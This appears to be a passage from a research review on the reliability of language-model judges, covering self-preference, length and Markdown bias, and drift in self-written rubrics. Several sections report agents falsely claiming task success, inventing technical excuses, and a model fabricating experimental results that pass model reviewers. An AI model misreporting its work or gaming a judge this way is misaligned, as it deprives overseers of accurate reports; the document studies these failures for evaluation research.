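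More reasoning did not help on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers set Claude Sonnet 4.5's effort explicitly instead of using the default, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. It apparently corrected more of its errors about other models' answers than about its own.

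A committee of judges helped more. It consisted of the largest judge from each of the five families and decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratios for three of the other four members' programs also fell clearly. On IFEval, no change was statistically clear.

Some bias towards GPT-5 survives even though four of the five voters are other models, partly because the judges share mistakes. On tests that every model had failed, where any pass was wrong, the judges' passes coincided more often than chance would predict. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the voters make. The remaining ratio of 4.18 probably also reflects how hard GPT-5's failures are to detect, so it may not all be self-preference.

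Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of committees mainly to accurate members and less to a mix of model families. Their regression is weak evidence about how to assemble a committee, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which a vote does not change. Disagreement among judges is also useful, since self-preference fell when the researchers dropped the IFEval criteria on which judges often disagreed.

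### Does a judge recognise its own writing?

An early explanation was that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that self-preference grew with this ability. They called this initial evidence for the explanation.

More recent work on code suggests that recognition is less important. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models one program at a time and asked each model whether it had written the program. Corrected for how readily each model says yes, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never claimed authorship in 1,668 attempts. When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, they did well mostly when theirs was longer. They seem to have assumed that the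 longer or better-documented program was theirs.

The researchers then had models choose the better of two programs with the authorship hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own programs to DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of cases, while two other judges chose Haiku's in about 64%. This was the only clear self-preference in the experiment. It disappeared when the researchers removed comments, documentation and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) and replaced the names of local variables. Haiku also preferred documented code when neither program was its own, which suggests that its apparent favouritism was largely a preference for documentation, which its own code includes.

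Most of these judges were small or fast models, and the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines. A stronger model might recognise its own work better in longer programs. But GPT-5, the only flagship model among the judges, showed no self-preference against DeepSeek-V3 in these blind comparisons, so its ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench probably does not come from a general preference for its own style.

Pombal and colleagues' result points the other way. They asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges claimed as their own and 0.72 for the rest. Recognition could explain this difference, but so could the habit that Barkhordar and Thapa observed. A judge that finds a program convincing may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it.

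Telling judges who wrote an answer has had mixed effects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by about 8%. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. Labels matter more in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that naming the author can bias a judge for or against an answer.

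### Familiar text and shared mistakes

Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a judge could also favour text that is familiar to it, even if it cannot identify who wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and perplexity measures how surprising a text is under those probabilities. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity, so a judge that rewards low-perplexity text will favour its own work and anything similar.

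Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity fully explains self-preference by sorting answers into four groups by perplexity. If it does, self-preference should disappear among equally familiar answers. In the most familiar quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. Familiarity may therefore account for much of the bias on some tasks, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the bias on code.

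The remaining explanation is that the judge repeats the mistake that produced the answer. A judge that misreads the library's renewal rule will pass any program with the same misreading, whoever wrote it. Programs written by the same model are the most likely to contain that error, so the judge's ratio rises above 1 even if authorship itself has no effect on its verdicts.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the apparent favouritism can come from a judge not knowing the answer. Earlier studies asked judges to choose between their own wrong answer and another model's correct one, and treated a vote for the wrong answer as self-preference. As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer to each question with a third model's wrong answer, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement.

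Llama 3.1 70B was a poor judge of the mathematics problems it had got wrong, but it didn't favour itself. It gave its own answer a 28% chance of being the better one, and other models' wrong answers about 30%. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 54% and others' about 34%, which suggests a preference, though this result rests on only 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In a repeat of the summarisation experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voted for their own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones.

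This result comes from older models and direct comparisons between answers, so the 10.4% figure shouldn't be applied to rubrics. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models often kept more of their self-preference after the correction. That fits the finding that GPT-5 still gave its own programs too much credit on tests that another model had also failed.

A shared final answer can't fully explain the judge's remaining preference for its own work. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only third-model answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's, and the results were similar, though noisier. The remaining preference may come from the wording of an answer or the reasoning that leads to it.

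There is indirect evidence from code that mistakes shared within a model family make judges more lenient. According to the ratios that Pombal and colleagues report, gpt-oss-120B marked as passed about 30% of the tests that GPT-5's programs had failed, compared with 20% of those that its own programs had failed. Self-recognition can't explain why it was more lenient with GPT-5 than with itself. The two models may reason about code in similar ways, or GPT-5's errors may be subtler. A more direct test would be to rewrite GPT-5's failed programs in a neutral style and have GPT-5 judge them again. If GPT-5 still passed them, the programs' original style could not be the cause.

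If an agent's own model grades its work, a bad draft can pass because the judge favours it or because the judge makes the same mistake as the agent. Hiding the author or rewriting the text can only help with favouritism. To catch a shared mistake, the judge needs knowledge the agent lacked, or evidence such as a test result.

### What a fresh context removes

Some products, including Anthropic's Outcomes, run the same model as agent and judge but give the judge a separate context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the effect of this separation. Models wrote repairs for real software problems and rated how likely each repair was to be correct. They gave the rating in the same response, in the next turn, or in a new conversation that did not say who wrote the repair. The researchers then ran the projects' tests on the repairs.

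When the model rated repairs in a new conversation, 99% of the time it rated one that passed the tests higher than one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated a repair in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect repairs. When the researchers inserted another model's repair into the conversation as if the model had written it, the model distinguished good repairs from bad ones as well as it did in a new conversation, so the drop depended on the model having actually written the repair.

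Stating in the prompt who wrote the code made little difference. In a related test with insecure code, this information usually changed the average risk rating by less than half a point out of 10. Letting the judge reason at greater length did not reliably reduce the bias.

The 99% accuracy does not hold for fresh reviewers in general. In the BOBA study, reviewers also worked without the author's conversation, but they were right only 53% of the time on code that agents had submitted as finished. Khullar and colleagues used single attempts at problems that a weaker model had failed, where wrong repairs were probably easier to identify.

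A model that judges its own work in a fresh context still has the same blind spots and preferences. In Pombal and colleagues' study, judges graded each answer outside the conversation in which it was written, yet GPT-5 marked as passed 38% of the tests its own answers had failed.

Having the original conversation in context is less of a problem for a model judging changes to its own draft when someone else has already found the error. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) used 85 drafts that broke an IFEval instruction, each paired with a small edit that a program had confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft, still in its original conversation, rejected 15.3% of these edits. Models from other families, seeing the draft for the first time, rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the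 outside models varied widely in strictness, so the experiment can't rule out a modest bias. But a model that overlooks an error in its own draft may still accept a specific correction from a judge.

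## Do length, formatting and confident claims raise the score?

Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred documented code even when it had written neither program, so its verdict depended partly on presentation. Any agent can exploit such a preference by lengthening a report, adding headings or describing its results more confidently, without improving the work.

Good answers are often longer and better organised than bad ones, so a judge that gives long, structured answers higher scores may be correct. To show a bias, an experiment has to change the presentation while keeping the quality the same.

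### Length

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher when quality is equal. The term goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues on MT-Bench, a benchmark for comparing chatbots. A test for this bias needs two answers that differ in length but contain the same information. One method is to have a model pad an answer with on-topic but redundant sentences, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did. Another is to use pairs of answers that people have rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) applied this second method to spoken answers and found that every judge preferred the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

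Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is

$$b=P(\text{prefers longer})-P(\text{prefers shorter})$$

so 0 means no preference and 1 means that the judge always picks the padded answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, which means it chose the padded answer 22 more times than the short one. Two Gemini models also favoured padding. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer, but with only 50 pairs this could be chance.

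These judges also recognised when a longer answer was more complete. Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off and was missing content, and each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. An agent therefore does better with all five judges by answering completely, and with three of them by padding.

A much larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to show that the problem has nearly disappeared. It tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on pairs of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

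But in ordinary answers, length varies with quality, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of padding. The five judges in both studies illustrate this problem.

| Judge | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
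| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The three judges that favoured padding have the lowest correlations, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence that a judge resists padding. This also applies to the 2026 models.

The evidence that newer judges recognise correct answers is stronger. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o, released in 2024, agreed with 66.7% of the labels, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.4%. On MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, all three models agreed with people between 83% and 85% of the time. A judge that can work out the right answer can rely less on length, but only on tasks that have a right answer.

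### Layout

Formatting is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can change it without changing the wording. Soumik gave the same five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type. Each version appeared first in half of the comparisons, so a preference for the first answer couldn't explain the result. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred Markdown even though it had shown no preference for padding.

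Structure may be a real merit, since headings help readers find things and people who compare chatbots seem to favour formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed votes from a French website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold went with 19% higher odds of winning, which means a 54% chance instead of 50% for two otherwise evenly matched answers. The estimate adjusts for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting, but answers with more bold type may still differ in length and content.

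Soumik checked the objection by having two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. On average, they chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o was close at 53%, but the other four judges chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. If the human preference reflects a real advantage in readability, these four judges gave that advantage too much credit. The human rate is imprecise because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs, so the excess is uncertain for the judge at 73% and much harder to dismiss for the one at 97%.

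*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a minimal test that puts a single bullet point in front of an otherwise identical answer, and notes that the result depends on the answer's length. A bias measured on short answers may therefore be larger or smaller on an agent's ten-page report.

All of these judges compared two answers, whereas most rubric-based systems check one answer against each criterion in turn. Layout probably has less effect on a criterion such as "states the cause" than on "is clearly presented". Layout and length can also raise a rubric score without any bias in the judge. The web server rubric gave a point for headings, so an accurate judge has to award that point to an answer with headings. When a rubric mostly lists things to mention, a longer answer can mention more of them, which is one reason answers can grow longer in training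 against rubrics.

### Confident accounts of failed work

To test whether confident wording raises the score, an experimenter has to keep the facts constant and change only the wording. Agents suit this test because they leave a record of what they did. At each step, a typical web agent receives a screenshot, writes down its reasoning and takes an action such as clicking a button. The judge often reads all three, so its evidence includes the agent's own description of its work.

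*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judges on 800 trajectories of web agents doing tasks such as shopping and booking. The researchers had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning but kept the screenshots and actions the same, so any change in the verdict had to come from the wording of the reasoning. They then measured how much each judge's false-positive rate rose.

Some rewrites changed only the style. More confident reasoning raised the false-positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, while reasoning that sounded slow and careful had less effect. Other rewrites made false claims about progress, invented technical problems to excuse a failure, or quietly redefined the task. False claims of progress raised the rate most, by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. In one case, an agent picked the wrong check-in date for a hotel. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the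 run as a failure, but changed this to a success when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the date was right, even though the record still included the click on the wrong date.

Poor image reading explains only part of this. False claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27.3 points with screenshots, and still raised it by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions. In many cases, the judge accepted the claim even though the written description contradicted it.

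Judges with stronger visual reasoning, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were harder to mislead. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of false progress claims from 7.5 to 3 points for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o. Having each judge write a rubric of key requirements and check the run against it helped some judges and made little difference to others.

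Hiding the reasoning from the judge prevents this kind of deception, but judges also recognised fewer genuine successes without it, by up to about 13 points for o4-mini. Judges probably use the reasoning to work out the purpose of actions that are unclear on their own, such as a click on an unlabelled button.

An ordinary instruction about tone can have a similar effect. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran two agents based on GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told one to describe problems faithfully and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The two completed nearly the same share of tasks, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9 points. The confident agent also played down real problems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

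### When agents mislead judges without being asked

Agents can also write misleading accounts without any such instruction. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from web agents based on four models. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning to decide whether each run had succeeded. In a sample that two experts reviewed separately, they agreed on 89.3% of the runs.

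The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of twelve judges, mainly on precision, the share of runs marked as successful that really were. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. If a developer used these verdicts to select training examples, a large share of the examples would be failed runs.

In several of these errors, the judge accepted the agent's account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, never succeeded, and then wrote that it had. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run.

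Some judges seem to make little use of evidence beyond the agent's actions and reasoning. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it saw only those, and 62.1% when it also saw a screenshot of the final page and a text version of the page's structure.

Such errors can also change which agent looks best. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, the experts found that agents based on GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of runs and agents based on Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed the order. Self-preference can't explain this, because GPT-4o overrated the other model's agents by more than its own.

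Fixed rules had the opposite weakness. The benchmarks' official checks passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, although 83.8% of the runs they passed were successful. One check rejected an agent that named the right national park in a full sentence, because the rule required the name alone. Developers who replace such rules with a model judge therefore accept many more successful runs, but also more failed ones.

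The judges in both studies are at least a year old, and the gains on JudgeBench suggest that current models would do better. But while a strong judge can check a mathematics answer by solving the problem itself, it needs access to the page to check whether a filter was applied. Claude Code's /goal judge lacks that access because it receives only the conversation. The judge in Outcomes can open the finished files, but that helps less when the file is a report of what the agent did.

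### Papers about experiments that never took place

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete papers on topics in AI research without running any experiments. The model invented the results and made figures from them. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper against a shared rubric, and the researchers averaged their overall scores. The reviewers couldn't run code or check data.

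The researchers set the bar for acceptance by having the same model reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted 31.73% of its submissions. With a threshold average score of 7, the model reviewers accepted about the same share of real papers as the conference did. At a looser threshold of 6.67, a paper had an estimated chance of at least 50% of acceptance by the human reviewers.

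Each set of fabricated papers emphasised a different way of appearing convincing.

| Emphasis of the fabricated papers | Accepted at the stricter threshold | Accepted at the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polished writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% |
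| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% |

Even the least successful set passed the stricter threshold about as often as real submissions passed at the conference. Exaggerated results worked better than polish. This is consistent with the finding that false claims of progress mislead judges of web agents more than a confident style does. A reviewer who can't check the data has no obvious reason to withhold a high score, since the claimed improvements would deserve one if they were real.

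The figures don't show how much the presentation contributed. Jiang and colleagues did not test plainly written fabricated papers, so papers in GPT-5's ordinary style might have achieved much of the 44% that the polished ones did. They also did not ask human reviewers to assess the fabricated papers, and people too find it hard to detect invented data from a manuscript alone.

### When the rules discourage doubt

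Developers can write rules against such weaknesses, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did when it trained its model Kimi K2. For work with no exact test, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 judges its own answers. It compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and the resulting ranking is the reward.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report, describes main rubrics that cover clarity, relevance, natural conversation and objectivity. Two stricter rules prohibit opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. Both could raise the score without improving the answer. The second rule excludes the kind of claim that misled the judges of web agents. It also covers self-praise, one of the biases that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* deliberately added to a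 judge during training.

The Kimi K2 report warns that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, but it does not measure this effect. It says that the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging, and that the clarity rubric rewards a single, decisive answer. However, neither of the two strict rules as printed mentions hedging, so the judge may have applied the ban on self-assessment more broadly than its wording suggests.

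A rule that penalises hedged wording penalises useful statements of uncertainty along with empty disclaimers. For example, "the disk probably filled up, though the log for that hour is missing" helps the user judge how far to trust the diagnosis and what to check next. Discouraging general disclaimers that an answer may be wrong is reasonable, because they fit any answer and give the reader no information, and an agent could add them everywhere to look careful. Similarly, a rule against long answers penalises useful detail as well as padding.

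A small calculation shows how this becomes a bias. Suppose an agent thinks its diagnosis is right with probability $p$. A correct diagnosis earns 1 point whether or not the agent hedges, and a wrong one earns nothing. If hedging costs a penalty $h$, the expected scores are

$$\text{confident}=p,\qquad \text{hedged}=p-h$$

The confident answer scores higher at every value of $p$, so even an agent that is only 10% sure gets a higher score by writing as if it were certain. This is true even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

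Honest doubt can pay only if a confident mistake costs more than a hedged one. Suppose the rubric subtracts a further amount $c$ when a confident diagnosis turns out to be wrong. The expected score of the confident answer is then $p-(1-p)c$, and hedging is better when

$$p<1-\frac{h}{c}$$

With $h=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, the agent maximizes its expected score by hedging whenever it is less than 80% sure. This assumes the judge notices every mistake. If the judge misses 60% of them, the average penalty for a confident mistake falls to 0.2, and hedging helps only when the agent is less than 50% sure. If it misses 80%, the average penalty falls to 0.1 and hedging never helps.

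A penalty for unjustified confidence depends on how well the judge can detect errors. Moonshot AI tries to improve that ability by continually updating Kimi K2's judge on tasks with checkable answers. This can teach the judge that a confident answer to a mathematics problem was wrong, but the judge may have no way to find out whether an answer to an open-ended question is wrong.

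## Do self-written rubrics drift toward what is easy to satisfy?

A rubric can lose its value even if its wording stays the same, and a model that writes its own rubric can also change the wording. "Drift" may refer to either change, and it has at least four causes, which need different remedies.

Suppose the agent in the web server example has already drafted a tidy report that doesn't state the cause. If it then writes a rubric that covers only sources, headings and a timeline, the rubric is too easy from the start because the draft already meets its criteria.

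Saturation happens because the policy improves. Early in training, the criterion "gives sources" may separate good answers from bad ones. Once every answer gives sources, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and no longer distinguishes between answers, even though the answers did get better.

A fixed rubric can also become outdated when new faults appear. If the policy starts to cite log files that don't exist, a rubric that only requires the answer to give sources will reward the fabrication.

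If the rubric writer is itself being trained, it learns to write the rubrics that earn it the most reward. If the judge recognises exact phrases more reliably than sound reasoning, the writer will learn to produce rubrics that require exact phrases.

### What the rubric writer earns

A trained writer moves towards easy criteria only if its reward favours them. Take eight answers and one yes-or-no criterion, and let $p$ be the share of answers that pass. A writer that earns the average score gets $p$, so it does best when everything passes. A writer that earns the spread of the scores, measured by their standard deviation, gets

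$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is highest when half the answers pass.

| Answers that pass | Writer earns the average score | Writer earns the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A rubric writer rewarded for the average score will favor easy criteria such as "mentions the server" over harder ones such as "states the cause". If the reward is instead the spread of scores across answers, a criterion earns nothing when every answer meets it, as with "mentions the server", or when no answer can.

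But a wide spread doesn't make a criterion good. "Uses the word 'furthermore'" has the maximum spread if half the answers happen to use it. The writer's reward also needs some indication of which answers are better, and recent projects get this from very different sources.

### A rubric that contains the answer

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write the rubrics for them. The two roles took turns, with 50 training steps each. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged the answers, and its weights never changed. For each rubric, the writer earned

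$$0.7\,[J(a^+)-J(a^-)]+0.3\,F$$

where $J(a^+)$ and $J(a^-)$ are the judge's scores for a better and a worse answer under that rubric, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. No person decided which answer was better. The main method was to take one answer from the current policy and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, and to assume that the newer one was better.

One test question asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the model wrote five equally weighted criteria, including one that the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area". To apply that criterion, the judge has to solve the problem itself. After training, the model put 80% of the weight on a single criterion, that the answer is 144 and follows from the given perimeter, so the judge needs to do little more than look for the number.

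The writer was already using this strategy at step 100, when its top criterion for the question contained 144. Later versions mostly added detail, which didn't always make the criterion clearer. At step 500, it described 144 as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which can be read as 144 or 288.

Across 100 test prompts, the share of criteria that contained a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, while the share that were only short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The average length of a criterion rose from 57 to 112 characters.

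The rubrics therefore became easier to check, but not necessarily easier to satisfy, since an answer still has to contain 144. However, favoring what a small judge can check may reduce the weight given to other qualities. For a user who felt constant dread, the rubric at step 100 gave 30% of the weight to clear, empathetic language. At step 1,000, tone had 10%, and 60% went to a criterion for coping strategies, with examples such as grounding techniques. A judge can check for listed techniques more easily than it can assess empathy.

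The share of criteria that mentioned correctness similarly fell from 26.0% to 9.7% when Li and colleagues used a different prompt for the rubric writer, while the number of criteria per rubric grew from 4.9 to 11.4. They explain that specific checks replaced general ones, but the share of criteria with specific values rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%. These figures imply that each rubric still had about one correctness criterion, now alongside ten others instead of four. The percentages are rough because the criteria were classified by keyword.

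### When a built-in answer helps, and when it does harm

A specific value in a rubric is safe if it comes from the task. When a user asked for the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph, the trained rubric writer copied that requirement into a criterion, so the judge no longer had to figure out which keyword "Keyword Frequency" meant. The number 144 is riskier because the writer had to work it out.

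This still helps if the writer is more reliable than the judge. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge prefers the right answers, the small judge scored 26.2% with rubrics the writer produced before training and 46.0% with rubrics it produced afterward. The trained writer's rubrics also raised the score of a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, from 39.7% to 62.4%, so they helped a judge that had not shaped them.

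The trained policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1. This is weaker evidence for the rubrics, because a variant with a simpler reward and no format bonus reached 69.5% even though only 23% of its rubrics had the required format by the end of training.

A self-written rubric, like a self-written test, can contain the same mistake as the answers it grades. Suppose the model often mistakes half the perimeter for the side of the square and gets 24 × 24 = 576. In a group of eight answers, six say 576 and two say 144. If the rubric also says 576 and the answers are otherwise equal, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and each correct answer −1.73. The update then makes the correct answer less likely, even though the judge applied the rubric without error.

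The writer's reward doesn't reliably correct this. If the newer answer in a pair is 576 and the older one is 144, the writer gets a higher reward for putting 576 in the rubric, even if 576 is wrong. The method works well where the model is usually right and its mistakes vary, because the rubric then usually contains the correct value. Where the model tends to make one particular mistake, training can entrench it. Li and colleagues report how many criteria contain a specific value, but not how many of those values are wrong.

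The assumption that newer answers are better has a similar weakness. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the newer answer in most pairs will be longer, and the rubric writer can get a higher reward by favoring length in its criteria.

Questions with no valid answer directly test a rubric writer that has learned to put a number in its top criterion. For example, a rectangle with a perimeter of 48 has a largest possible area but no smallest one, since the area can be arbitrarily close to zero. A good rubric for the smallest area would reward an answer that explains this. The writer might invent a number instead, and the rubric would then give most of its marks to an answer with that number and few to one that correctly says there is no smallest area.

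### Why saturation returns

This training doesn't seem to prevent saturation, even though the writer gets no reward for a criterion that both answers in a pair meet. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in the same alternating way and regularly checked 100 fixed prompts. At step 200, all answers in the group got the same score for 32% of prompts, which left GRPO nothing to learn from those groups. The share stayed between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0%.

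A possible reason is that the writer is rewarded for separating new answers from old ones, whereas GRPO compares new answers with one another. If old answers lacked sources and all new ones have them, the criterion "gives sources" earns the writer a large reward but gives the policy no training signal, because every new answer scores the same on it.

Identical scores can also mean that the answers are nearly identical, in which case a sharper rubric won't help. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. If the answers differ but the scores don't, their system saves the case to train the rubric writer. If the answers are too similar, it leaves them out of the policy update.

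### Correct answers as a safeguard

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether a criterion is related to correctness. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*. One model solved the problems and wrote criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate judge with fixed weights decided which solutions met each criterion.

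A criterion counted as valid if some solutions met it and others did not, and if meeting it had a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. Only valid criteria affected the solver's reward. The writer's reward was the fraction of its criteria that were valid, plus a bonus for correct format, so three valid criteria out of five gave it 0.6 before the bonus. The validity rule would remove a criterion that requires 576, because the solutions that meet it are wrong.

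Sheng and colleagues then removed the validity reward, so the writer earned only the format bonus. The solver's score on the rubrics rose during training, but the link between meeting the criteria and answering correctly did not change. With the validity reward, that link grew stronger and the solver's rubric score fell, which suggests that the criteria became more demanding. Final accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was also higher with the validity reward than without it.

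This is the clearest evidence here that self-written criteria can become easier to satisfy. But the weaker version gave the writer no incentive to write easy criteria or to raise the standard as the solver improved, so the result looks more like saturation than like a writer favouring its own work.

The full method improved accuracy slightly on most benchmarks compared with training on final answers alone. For the 8B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 34.79% to 37.50%. In another test, the solver improved even when its only reward came from the rubrics, while random rewards didn't help. Correct answers still affected the rubric reward indirectly, because they determined which criteria were valid.

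The validity reward doesn't force a writer to be specific either, because a vague criterion can correlate with correct answers just as well as a precise one. When Li and colleagues ran this method with their small judge, the share of criteria that were only short labels rose from 15.3% to 28.1%. The method also depends on tasks with known answers, and Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether it works on other tasks.

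### Fixed criteria and a check on new ones

Two projects with nearly identical names tackle tasks that have no answer key. The first, *EVORUBRIC* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), divided the rubric into a fixed part and a changing part. Before training, the model wrote two to eight base criteria for each question, which stayed in place throughout. During training, the same model read the policy's current answers and proposed criteria that the rubric lacked. A pool held up to ten of these per question, and the system removed a criterion once every answer met it or, if the criterion described a fault, once every answer avoided it.

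Removing saturated criteria makes room for new distinctions, but it can also let old faults return. Suppose a criterion penalises answers that recommend a dangerous dose, and the policy has stopped making that mistake. The criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, so it is dropped from the pool, and a later version of the policy could make the mistake again without a penalty. Base criteria protect against this because they are never removed, but they only cover faults that someone thought of beforehand.

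Training rewarded the rubric-writing model more for criteria that distinguished between the current answers, and for sets of criteria whose scores agreed with those of other sets it had written for the same question. Agreement doesn't prove that the criteria are right, since the same model wrote all the sets. A frozen copy of the starting model therefore screened each criterion for factual errors, duplication and unjustified demands about length or style.

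Guan and colleagues removed some of these parts one at a time in their medical experiments. The full system scored 45.13 on HealthBench with the 8B model. Without the reward for separating answers, it scored 38.92, about the same as training on a fixed rubric (38.89). Without the validity check, the HealthBench score fell only to 43.13, but the score on a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, fell from 53.75 to 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. No experiment removed only the base criteria or only the retirement of saturated criteria, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

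Three annotators also read the criteria in the pools for 20 medical questions after each pass through the training data. The table shows how many they considered invalid.

| Pass through the data | Invalid with the check | Invalid without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 39.1% |

By the end of the run without the check, 15.6% of criteria conflicted with medical facts, and another 5.2% rewarded length for its own sake. The writer earned rewards for separation and agreement throughout this run, so those two rewards did not keep the criteria sound. Even with the check, the invalid share grew almost fivefold, but only to 8 of 157 criteria. The checker agreed with the annotators 78.5% of the time.

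Better scores didn't clearly mean more accurate answers. Annotators compared this system's answers to 50 medical questions with those from a system whose criteria came from a separate, untrained model of the same size. They judged this system's answers more concise in 54% of cases and less concise in 10%. They judged them more factually correct in 40% of cases and less correct in 38%.

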